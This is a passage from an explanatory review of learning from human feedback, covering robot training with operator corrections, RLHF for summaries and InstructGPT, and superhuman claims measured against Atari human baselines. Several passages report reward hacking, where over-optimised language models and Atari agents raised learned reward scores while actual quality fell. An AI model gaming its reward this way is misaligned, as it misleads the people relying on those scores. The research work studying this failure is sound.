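HG-DAgger trains the robot to match the operator's actions. If the operator pauses before pushing in a memory card, a perfect imitator pauses too. If the operator goes around an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next, a network that averages the two may send the robot straight into it. More data of the same kind does not always help. In object flipping, imitation succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

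RL trains the robot on results, and the discount factor makes earlier success worth more. In memory card insertion, the discount factor was 0.97 per step, with ten steps a second. The imitation policy took 8.3 seconds on average, and a success after that long is worth 0.97⁸³, or about 0.08, at the start of the attempt. A success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.23, nearly three times as much. Training therefore favors dropping the operator's pauses, even without an explicit instruction to move faster.

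The robot also learns from practice how to deal with its own mistakes. Luo and colleagues plotted the gripper's paths during memory card training and found that they gradually formed a funnel, wide at the start and narrow at the slot. The paths stayed more scattered under HG-DAgger. In dashboard assembly, the robot learned to lift both arms when the parts jammed, then approach again.

### "Superhuman" and "first"

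Luo and colleagues claim "super-human cycle times on almost all of the tasks". They base this on the times in the table, where the comparison is with a robot that imitates people. They report no times for a person doing the tasks by hand or by remote control. The nearest figure is their rough assumption that a demonstration takes about ten seconds, which they used to estimate how much data to collect. *GAINS* (2026), a later paper on robot learning, credits HIL-SERL with superhuman performance without saying what it was compared with.

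Two other papers compare a robot directly with its demonstrator. In *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot routed two cables in 57 steps, while the shortest of its 20 demonstrations took 61. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a robot learned to insert a plug in 54 steps from a demonstration that took 99. These results show that RL can improve on a demonstration, but each comes from a single selected run, and Liu, Yu and colleagues describe their demonstration as non-optimal. In both cases the demonstrator worked through a controller, which is slower and clumsier than using one's hands.

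The HIL-SERL paper also claims that, to its authors' knowledge, the system is "the first to achieve dual-arm coordination" from camera images by training physical robots with RL. It makes the same claim for knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip and for assembling a timing belt. An earlier robot had pushed out Jenga blocks, but slowly and without a whip.

The robot learned the Jenga task without live corrections because Luo and colleagues judged it impractical to intervene in an attempt lasting two seconds. They gave the robot 30 demonstrations, and then a person, instead of the classifier, marked each attempt as a success or failure. Jianlan Luo told Tech Briefs that the robot's first success "really shocked me".

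### Getting more from each correction

Several groups have since tried to reduce how much human help HIL-SERL needs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that HIL-SERL gives credit to the wrong actions. If the robot drifts off course and the operator takes over and completes the task, the reward can raise the critic's estimate of the drifting as well as of the operator's correction.

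The PACT system learns from demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. When the estimate drops before the operator takes over, PACT lowers the critic's targets for the actions responsible. It also trains the actor towards the operator's correction and away from the action it replaced. Across five tasks, average success was 58.0% with HIL-SERL and 82.5% with PACT, and the operator's share of the steps fell from 47.1% to 32.3%.

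*E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discards some of the operator's corrections. It estimates how much each recorded step would change the entropy of the policy, and leaves out steps with a very large effect or almost none when it updates the actor. Steps with a very large effect can make the robot settle on one behaviour too early, while steps with almost none slow down learning. In the three tasks where Deng and colleagues examined the discarded steps, most came from human interventions.

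E2HiL raised success by 24.9% and cut interventions by 9.3% on average over ten tasks. In the six tasks on one of its two robots, success rose from 66.7% to 84.2%, while the share of steps in which the operator moved the robot fell from 59.4% to 50.0%.

### How closely to follow the operator

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, start from a policy that imitates 20 demonstrations, freeze it, and train a second network to adjust its actions. The robot performs the sum of the two:

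action = imitation policy's action + learned adjustment.

The adjustment starts at zero, so the robot begins with everything it learned by imitation. When the operator takes over, the difference between the operator's action and the frozen policy's action becomes a target for the adjustment. Res-HIL also penalises the three steps before a takeover, by 0.05 for the last and by 0.03 and 0.018 for the two before it. These penalties are small compared with the reward of 10 for success.

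The hardest task was to route a cable around a cylinder and plug it into a socket. HIL-SERL never succeeded. Res-HIL reached a success rate of 88% with two cameras and 100% with three, up from 46% and 70% for the frozen policies. Each method trained for 45 minutes, less than HIL-SERL had needed to learn any skill at Berkeley, so HIL-SERL might have learned the task with more time.

Corrections also used people's time a little better than extra demonstrations did. Recording 100 demonstrations of the cable task took about an hour, and policies that imitated them succeeded 80% and 92% of the time. Recording 20 demonstrations and then training with corrections for 45 minutes gave the better results above, and would take nearly as long.

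Another task in the same experiments shows a risk of training on results. The robot had to fit a lid into a vent one edge first, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL got the lid in every time, but pushed it straight through in 16% of trials. Res-HIL followed the proper sequence every time, but took 6.0 seconds per success, compared with 2.0 for HIL-SERL. It stayed close to the operator's demonstrations, which preserved the sequence and probably some of the operator's slowness too.

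*ReF-HIL* attempts a compromise. It learns which actions resemble those that people took in similar situations and draws a boundary, called a fence, around them. Inside the fence, the robot can choose whichever action the critic values most. Outside it, training pushes the robot back towards an action learned from successful human examples. The critic also learns from these examples so that it doesn't undervalue them early on.

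In five tasks, including cap unscrewing and cable routing, *ReF-HIL* reports final success rates of 91.7% to 100%. The robots first reached 90% after 18 to 63 minutes of training. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the learned human action inside the fence, success in cable routing was only 45% after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty. They ran each version only once.

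Even the limit that keeps the robot close to human actions can be too restrictive. In gear assembly, removing it raised success from 95% to 100% and halved the length of the attempts. In Diplomacy, a penalty for departing from human play helped because the agent had to fit in with people. Gear assembly has no such requirement, so human actions are useful there only as long as they are better than what the robot can find for itself.

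### Why HIL-SERL's results vary so much

HIL-SERL had a 100% success rate in its designers' laboratory and a far lower one in most of these later comparisons. The table shows the average success rate across the tasks in each paper, using the six-task results for E2HiL.

| New system | Tasks | HIL-SERL | New system's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2HiL | 6 | 66.7% | 84.2% |
| PACT | 5 | 58.0% | 82.5% |
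| Res-HIL | 5 | 55.6% | 96.8% |
| ReF-HIL | 5 | 5.0% | 96.3% |

The robots, tasks and operators all differed, and in each case the designers of a rival system ran HIL-SERL. Training was often shorter too, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in PACT's assembly task HIL-SERL trained for more than two hours and succeeded 10% of the time.

HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL in all five ReF-HIL tasks, by 86.7% to 16.7% in the easiest, which is the opposite of the Berkeley result. RL can outperform the operator only once the critic has learned which actions work, and until then a robot may do better by copying the operator. The large gains over HIL-SERL in these papers are therefore less informative than the tests in which researchers removed one part of their own system.

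### When the corrections are poor

Most of these methods assume that the operator's corrections are good, but *GAINS* argues that real interventions are often late, inconsistent or noisy. The problem is worst with humanoid robots, which are much harder to control remotely than a single arm.

In *ROVE* (2026), operators wore a virtual reality headset and controlled a humanoid robot through motion capture. Before taking over, they had to match the robot's pose, which was often close to failure. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled back a hand or spent time adjusting. HG-DAgger learned this hesitation along with the useful corrections. On both tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, it performed worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

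ROVE separates the awkward start of each takeover from the recovery that follows, and marks the end of the awkward part with the same penalty as a failure. Its critic also gives better outcomes in the data more weight than worse ones. The policy learns which recorded actions the critic expects to improve progress, so it doesn't have to copy them all equally. Over three rounds of practice and correction, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at the toaster.

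### Replacing the operator

Even when interventions are rare, the operator still has to watch for the next mistake. The twelve HIL-SERL skills took nearly 24 hours to train in total, and for several of them a person also had to reset the parts after each attempt. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that operators get tired, react inconsistently and cost too much for this approach to scale, but they measured training time, not fatigue or labour costs.

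Their system, AutoSERL, replaces the operator's corrections with rules based on a single demonstration. They first looked at when operators step in during HIL-SERL training: when the robot hovers in one place, moves away from the target or runs into an obstacle. AutoSERL handles these cases in three ways:

- If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the system guides it back, but only to a point further along.
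- If the robot stays stuck near the target for 20 steps, the system moves it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system stops intervening for good.

In a drawer-opening task, the robot's performance peaked and then declined when the interventions never stopped. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the robot relying too much on outside help.

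Researchers compared how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL took to reach 50 successes in 50 trials. HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations and had a human operator.

| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 | 6 |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging a coat hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

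The objects and the robot started in the same place every time, which suits a method that follows one recorded path. In a separate test where the plug's starting position varied by up to 3 centimetres, AutoSERL also learned more reliably than a version without interventions.

AutoSERL automates the corrections, but a person still labelled the outcomes that served as the reward. The rules also contain much of the operator's knowledge, because their designers had to work out in advance how the robot would fail and mark the two recovery points on the demonstration. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration is not enough when a task can go wrong in many ways.

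*UniIntervene* (2026) automates only part of the operator's job, using a recovery policy trained on many examples. When added to HIL-SERL in five tasks, it cut human interventions by 57% and raised average success from 81% to 88%. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that such a policy, too, becomes less reliable when the robot fails in a way its training examples did not cover.

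## Language models whose text is preferred to human writing

No simple test separates a good summary from a bad one, and a model that learns to summarise by imitating people picks up their careless summaries along with their good ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI further trained such models on people's comparisons of summaries. People then preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset.

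The dataset came from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, or very roughly 18 to 36 words. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships. In one, a man asks for advice about a first date the next day, when he and the woman will cycle to the beach. His own summary mentions the date, the beach and his nerves. The best model's summary adds that the date is tomorrow and that they are cycling.

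### From comparisons to summaries

The training resembles preference learning in Atari games, except that the policy is a language model and each action is the next token:

1. A model that had already learned to predict ordinary text learned to imitate the posters' summaries. This is the *supervised model*.
2. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries of the same post. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.
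3. A copy of the supervised model, with an extra output for the score, became the reward model. It learned to predict the labellers' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. Another copy became the policy. It wrote summaries, received one reward at the end of each, and learned by RL to score higher.

The labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities. Then they marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better. Stiennon and colleagues trained the labellers to share the researchers' idea of a good summary, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Much of the prior knowledge in the labels therefore came from the researchers, as it did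 when Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer an upright robot.

A KL penalty like the one in Diplomacy kept the policy close to the supervised model, but its weight was only 0.05. If the policy becomes 1,000 times as likely as the supervised model to write a certain summary, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 1,000, or about 0.35. A summary that scores 0.35 higher than another on the reward model has a predicted 59% chance of being preferred, so a modest expected improvement can outweigh the penalty for a large change.

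Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human feedback, to the posters' own in 61% of comparisons. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times as large in 43%, and those of a larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion weights, in about 70%. When labellers rated summaries on a seven-point scale, they gave the top overall score to 45% of the 6.7-billion-weight model's summaries, compared with 23% of the posters' and 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size. The summaries improved most in how much of the post's important information they covered. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes an independent reproduction of the work with the openly available Pythia models.

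Some of the gain in this experiment may come from more careful human input rather than from RL. The supervised models imitated whatever the posters had written, while labellers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons. A fair test would have had labellers spend similar time writing summaries for a supervised model to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues left it out because it would have cost too much. The experiment therefore doesn't show that comparisons teach a model more than good demonstrations would.

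### Optimising the reward model too hard

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust the reward model by training a series of policies against an earlier version of it, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posters. The summaries improved at first. With further optimisation, the predicted scores kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, until higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

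The two main policies ended with KL divergences of 18 and 14 from their supervised models, while one of the over-optimised policies reached about 250. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, it wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continued in the same style. It used many of the same phrases for posts about a broken fridge and an unpaid share of the rent. The reward model's training data contained no labelled summaries like these, much as the training data for the frozen reward models in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments lacked the situations that the agents learned to exploit.

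Hand-written formulas have the same weakness. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard measure of overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the learned reward.

Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. Its labels trained smaller reward models, and its scores served as the truth. They tested RL and a simpler method called *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

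- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- RL: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results. The first term is the benefit of optimisation and the second is the damage. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more lowers the score.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

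How far a policy should move depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, and only if K is large enough. They too used labels from a large reward model, for up to 300,000 comparisons.

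Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in RL fits them too when GPT-4 judges the outputs.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to the varied requests customers sent to OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine model-written answers, with each ranking of nine giving 36 comparisons. The resulting InstructGPT models started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text from the internet.

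Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Models trained only to imitate answers written by contractors also did better than GPT-3, so part of the gain came from these demonstrations.

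Labellers preferred InstructGPT's text to that of an untuned model, not to human writing. Ouyang and colleagues say the training aligns a model with a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, but both groups came from the same hiring companies.

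### Better than which humans?

In the Reddit experiment, the human summaries were written by forum users at the end of their own posts. These users weren't professional writers and had never seen the labellers' instructions, which put the essence of the post first and conciseness near the end. A published NeurIPS review of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) calls the reference summaries "usually noisy". The labellers didn't write summaries for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the models wrote better than the people whose feedback trained them.

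News summaries from the web can be an even weaker standard. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their models on a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, using the news sites' bullet-point highlights as the reference summaries. Labellers gave the highlights 5.54 out of 7 on average and the first three sentences of the article 6.23, so a program that copies those sentences counts as "better than human" on this collection. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 the highlights left out a key point, often because the headline already covered it, and in 10 they added information that wasn't in the article.

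Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, held a version of InstructGPT to a higher standard. They paid six experienced freelance writers $4 per article for summaries of about 50 words, and prompted the model to write summaries of the same length. In blind comparisons, annotators preferred the two equally often. The annotators hardly agreed with one another, however, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Each annotator had stable preferences, and the overall tie is an average of these differing tastes.

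The freelancers paraphrased, while the model copied longer stretches of the article. One annotator who had also written summaries for the experiment paraphrased like the other writers, yet preferred the model's summaries in 57% of comparisons. People's comparisons may therefore reveal preferences that their demonstrations don't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on preferences could make use of this difference, but they couldn't test the idea because OpenAI hadn't published exactly how it trained the model.

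*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that model-written summaries won up to 84% of comparisons with summaries by freelance writers.

### How much of the gain is length?

Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to use most of their 48-token limit, and their summaries were longer than the posters'. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from each summary's author and the summaries' relative length, then set the lengths equal. This reduced the larger model's win rate over the posters from about 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

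The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time according to the paper's main text, and 66% according to an appendix.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a much larger effect in three other datasets. To measure how much of the gain doesn't come from writing more, they sorted answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much RL raised the reward within each. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length. The last three columns of the table give win rates against the supervised model.

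| Dataset | Reward gain not due to length | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward learned from preferences. But choosing the longest of eight answers did worse for WebGPT and RLCD, even though these answers were longer on average than those from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more.

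These win rates come from language models that simulate human annotators and may themselves favour long answers. The win rates cast doubt on many reported gains from RLHF, but less on the Reddit result, where people did the judging and the token limit prevented much padding.

Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable, since it can contain more of what the reader wants. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether a reward model should ignore length altogether.

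### Human preferences among newer rewards

Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward for language models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from RL with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the answer, and from RL with *rubrics*, in which a language model scores the answer against written criteria. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Rubrics extend RL to open-ended tasks, but training then depends on how well the judging model applies them.

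According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), recent technical reports, including those from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in 2026, suggest that rubrics, judging models and programmed checks matter in large-scale training. Neither paper estimates what share of training uses each kind of reward. That share would depend on whether it was measured in prompts, computing time or hours of human work.

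People still supply knowledge when a language model does the scoring. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had written an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, used these criteria to score a smaller model's answers, for about $12 in total. The average training score, which served as the reward, rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined. This decline differs from the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues saw, in which the reward keeps rising while quality falls.

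Such criteria, like the human game records in Go, are prior knowledge in the strict sense. Anyone can read the criteria, whereas a reward model stores what it learned from 64,832 comparisons in billions of weights.

Researchers also still use pairwise comparisons to evaluate finished models, though now often against another model's text rather than human writing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model's Chinese fiction won 80.8% of comparisons for writing quality against a rival labelled "Gem", but only 60.6% for following instructions.

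## How the superhuman and first-ever claims hold up

OpenAI's summarising models beat forum users, Deep TAMER beat a games tester, and AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. These are very different achievements, though people can call all three "better than humans".

| System | Task | Human feedback | Human comparator | Environment reward used? | Who gave the feedback | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
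| Deep TAMER | Bowling | Ratings | Nine trainers, one games tester | No | People | Superhuman |
| FRESH | Bowling and Skiing | Good or bad labels | One games tester | Yes | People, number not stated | Above an expert in Bowling, equal in Skiing |
| DQfD with a learned reward | Nine Atari games | Comparisons and demonstrations | One demonstrator | Only through synthetic labels | A person for demonstrations, mostly a program for comparisons | Superhuman in two games |
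| AlphaGo | Go | Recorded games | Two professionals | Yes | People | First |
| Diplodocus | No-press Diplomacy | Recorded games | 62 participants | Yes | People | Expert level |
| HIL-SERL | Twelve robot skills | Demonstrations and corrections | None | No, mostly a classifier trained on people's labels | People | Superhuman and first |
| OpenAI's summarising models | Reddit posts | Comparisons | The posts' authors | None exists | People | Preferred to human summaries |

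HIL-SERL is the only system in the table that its designers called both superhuman and a first, and the only one whose designers reported no human result.

### The human-normalised score

A hundred points is a good score in Bowling and a terrible one in Seaquest, so researchers need a common scale to compare results across Atari games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, used a scale on which random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%:

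score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

The human figure comes from one tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played it about 20 times, for up to five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% or more as human-level. Their agent, DQN, reached that level in 29 of 49 games.

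*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) lists Bowling scores of 23.1 for random play and 160.7 for the tester. FRESH averaged 187, so its normalised score is 100 × (187 − 23.1) / (160.7 − 23.1), or 119%. The last column of the next table uses the human world record instead of the tester's score. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) gives that record as 300. Rainbow is an improved version of DQN, and MuZero plans its moves with a learned model of the game. Neither used human feedback.

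| Player | Bowling score | Tester = 100% | Record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 23.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Rainbow | 30 | 5% | 2% |
| Games tester | 160.7 | 100% | 50% |
| Deep TAMER | about 180 | 114% | 57% |
| FRESH | 187 | 119% | 59% |
| MuZero | 260 | 172% | 86% |
| World record | 300 | 201% | 100% |

Both reference scores are uncertain. Xiao and colleagues claim that FRESH beat the expert by 21.4%, which implies that the tester scored 154, not 160.7. The record of 300 also conflicts with the maximum of 270 that Warnell and colleagues give. If the true maximum is 270 and we use it as the reference, FRESH scores 66% and MuZero 96%.

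The score for random play also affects how good a result looks. In Skiing, FRESH's score of −4,400 is 92% of the way from random play (about −17,100) to the record (−3,272), but its time is a third longer than the record. The percentage looks high because random play is so slow.

### The dispute over the tester

Toromanoff and colleagues argue that calling an agent superhuman for beating this tester is misleading. On a scale where the tester scores 100%, they found that the median world record was about 4,400%, compared with about 200% for Rainbow. They call the tester's scores a "beginner" baseline, although Mnih and colleagues describe the same person as an expert. The descriptions may differ because the tester was a professional but had only two hours of practice on each game.

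Toromanoff and colleagues tested Rainbow with no time limit on games and scored it with the human record as 100%. Its median score fell to 2.8%, and it beat the record in three of 58 games. Fan later compared leading agents with the records in all 57 games of the usual benchmark and found at least 35 records that none of them had broken. One of those agents, Agent57, was reported to be the first to beat the human score in every game, but that score is the tester's, so the claim depends on how well the tester played.

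The choice of human comparator can strengthen or weaken a superhuman claim. Ibarz and colleagues' agents were superhuman in Pong and Enduro compared with their own demonstrator. The same agents' average scores were higher than those of Mnih and colleagues' tester in five games (Pong, Enduro, Breakout, Hero and Qbert), but higher than the world record in none. The two human players also scored very differently from each other. In Pong, the tester averaged 14.6 and the demonstrator −8, while in Qbert the tester averaged 13,455 and the demonstrator 89,210. The tester's five-minute time limit may explain part of such differences.

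Averages across games can be especially misleading because a few games with extreme percentages can dominate them. In Video Pinball, the tester scored 17,668, hardly better than the 15,721 that Toromanoff and colleagues measured for random play. Agent57 scored 992,341, which is about 50,000% when scaled to the tester's score but 1.1% when scaled to the record. Fan's table lists random play as 0, so it puts Agent57 at 5,617% of the tester's score.

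The best defence of the tester's scores is that they provide a fixed scale for comparing agents. Fan accepts this advantage but rejects the scores as proof of superhuman play. Within one game, replacing the tester with a stronger player changes every agent's percentage but not the ranking of the agents, so researchers can still use the old scale to see whether a new agent plays Bowling better than DQN did in 2015.

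The defence is weaker when researchers combine scores across games, because changing the human score used for comparison changes how much each game counts. Fan reports that MuZero has a higher median than the agent GDI when scores are scaled to the tester's, but a lower one when they are scaled to the human record. Fan helped design GDI, which also did best on several of the other measures that Fan recommends.

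Agents must also play under the same time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that an agent that never dies in Enduro scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. They recommend removing the limit and stopping a game only if the agent goes five minutes without a reward. Fan prefers a limit of 30 minutes, since in games like Kangaroo an agent can go round in circles forever.

World records also have problems as a standard. A record is the best game that anyone has reported, sometimes after hours of play, while researchers usually report an agent's average. Toromanoff and colleagues count only scores above the record as superhuman, while Fan also counts a tie. In Pong, the record is 21, the highest possible score, so no agent can be superhuman under the first definition.

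### Trainers, experts, champions and speed

An agent that outperforms its trainer shows that people can teach a skill beyond their own level. Six of the nine Deep TAMER agents outperformed their trainers, and Warnell and colleagues report that the others at least matched theirs. Ibarz and colleagues' agents beat their demonstrator in Enduro, and in Pong when a program labelled the clips. Nobody measured how well the FRESH labellers could play Bowling or how well the Reddit labellers could write summaries.

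Beating an expert is a stronger result, but how strong depends on the expert's skill. Deep TAMER and FRESH beat a tester who had practiced Bowling for two hours, while AlphaGo beat the European Go champion. Diplodocus played about as well as the experts in its tournament, and the Reddit models beat people who were not experts.

Only AlphaGo has a good claim to have surpassed the best human players. It beat Lee Sedol, and its successor, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals. The Bowling agents trained on human feedback scored far below the record.

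A robot could also be superhuman by doing a job as reliably as a person but faster. Luo and colleagues claim this for HIL-SERL, but they compared its speed only with that of imitation policies, not people. Those policies failed about half the time, so even that comparison was not between equally reliable systems. To test the claim, researchers would need to time people inserting the same memory cards and count their failures. They should test people both with the remote controller and with their bare hands, because a robot could easily outperform people in only one of those conditions.

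Fan also requires a superhuman agent to learn as efficiently as a person, as well as play better. Agent57 trained on the equivalent of 52.7 years of continuous play. Deep TAMER does much better by this standard. Not counting the encoder's training, its agents took 15 minutes to beat a tester who had practised bowling for two hours, though they also had a trainer who already understood the game. Fan's requirement therefore favours human feedback if the trainer's knowledge doesn't count as part of the agent's learning.

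### What the "first" claims depend on

Whether a result counts as a first depends on the conditions. DeepMind (2016) described AlphaGo as the first program to defeat a professional Go player. Silver and colleagues were more exact, specifying a full-sized board and no handicap, both of which made the win harder.

HIL-SERL's main "first" claim is limited to RL that uses two arms and camera images and trains on physical robots. Such a claim can be true even if robots had done much of the task before. For example, a robot had learned to flip an object in a pan by 2010, but it relied on a motion capture system. Luo and colleagues say their system did this from camera images and succeeded far more often, but they don't claim it was the first to flip an object.

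The first robot to do a task doesn't necessarily do it better than a person. HIL-SERL's robot used a whip to knock out a Jenga block and succeeded every time, but nobody reported a human success rate on the same task.

### How much the feedback contributed

In Bowling, human labels may have partly made up for clipped rewards. Toromanoff and colleagues found that an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to avoid strikes and spares and to knock down the pins one by one, which may partly explain why Rainbow scored only 30. A fairer test of FRESH would compare it with an agent that had no labels but received the full score for a strike. Like Go-Explore, MuZero reached 260 without human feedback, but it used 20 billion frames, so the clear benefit of the feedback was faster learning.

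In Enduro, the demonstrations lowered the agent's score, so the superhuman result owed nothing to them.

The strongest superhuman result is in Go, where AlphaGo Zero showed that human games were unnecessary. Human input mattered much more to Diplodocus, the HIL-SERL robots and the summarising models, but their comparisons with people were weaker or missing. None of these experiments shows both that an agent surpassed the best humans and that it needed human feedback to do so.

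### Stricter standards since 2025

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, recommends a checklist by Wei and colleagues for superhuman claims because it makes researchers disclose whom they compared the system with and how they obtained the human result. In a 2025 review, Wei and colleagues examined a large sample of published human baselines, found systematic shortcomings in how researchers had made the comparisons, and drew up the checklist for designing, running and reporting them.

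*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires any report that includes a human baseline to state how many people took part and what their qualifications were. It also warns that small samples give unreliable baselines. Mnih and colleagues' paper meets the requirement, but its baseline comes from one person. The HIL-SERL paper has no human baseline, a problem the requirement does not cover because it applies only to reports that include one.

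*Position* (2026) tests claims that one AI model is better than another, but its tests could also apply to comparisons with people. It checks whether the better model wins on at least 60% of tasks, whether its lead is large enough compared with the variation in scores, and whether the result is statistically robust. It calls these thresholds lenient and cites an earlier recommendation that one algorithm should have at least a 75% chance of beating another. Six of the nine Deep TAMER agents (67%) beat their trainers, which would pass the 60% threshold but fail the 75% one.

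## Reward models for aircraft handling that people can read

Researchers also hope that adding human knowledge will make a system easier to understand. In von Rueden and colleagues' taxonomy, this is a side effect of using prior knowledge. Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), a partly overlapping team, made it the main subject of *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*. They argue that people can often read the added knowledge directly, which makes the whole system easier to interpret.

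One example is a film recommender that reaches each recommendation by following links in a knowledge graph, such as the link between a film and its director. Users can see the chain of links that led to a recommendation. But a neural network scores the chains, and nobody can read why it scores one higher than another, so the system is only partly readable.

The argument fits human feedback less well than it fits knowledge graphs. In Beckh and colleagues' table of methods, every entry under human feedback concerns either ways of explaining a model or corrections to such explanations, and none shows feedback making the model itself more readable. This is probably because most reward models, like the one for Reddit summaries, are neural networks that nobody can read. Beckh and colleagues list translating intuitive feedback into more formal knowledge as an open problem. They also found that researchers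 often don't measure how much the added knowledge improves interpretability, and that those who do haven't agreed on a measure.

### Growing a tree from comparisons of flights

In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) tried to capture the judgement of fast-jet pilots in a model people can read. These pilots can recognise good flying but can't always explain what makes it good. The model, called a *reward tree*, is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the aircraft that ends in a reward.

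The agent flies a simulated jet in three tasks, each involving a second jet:

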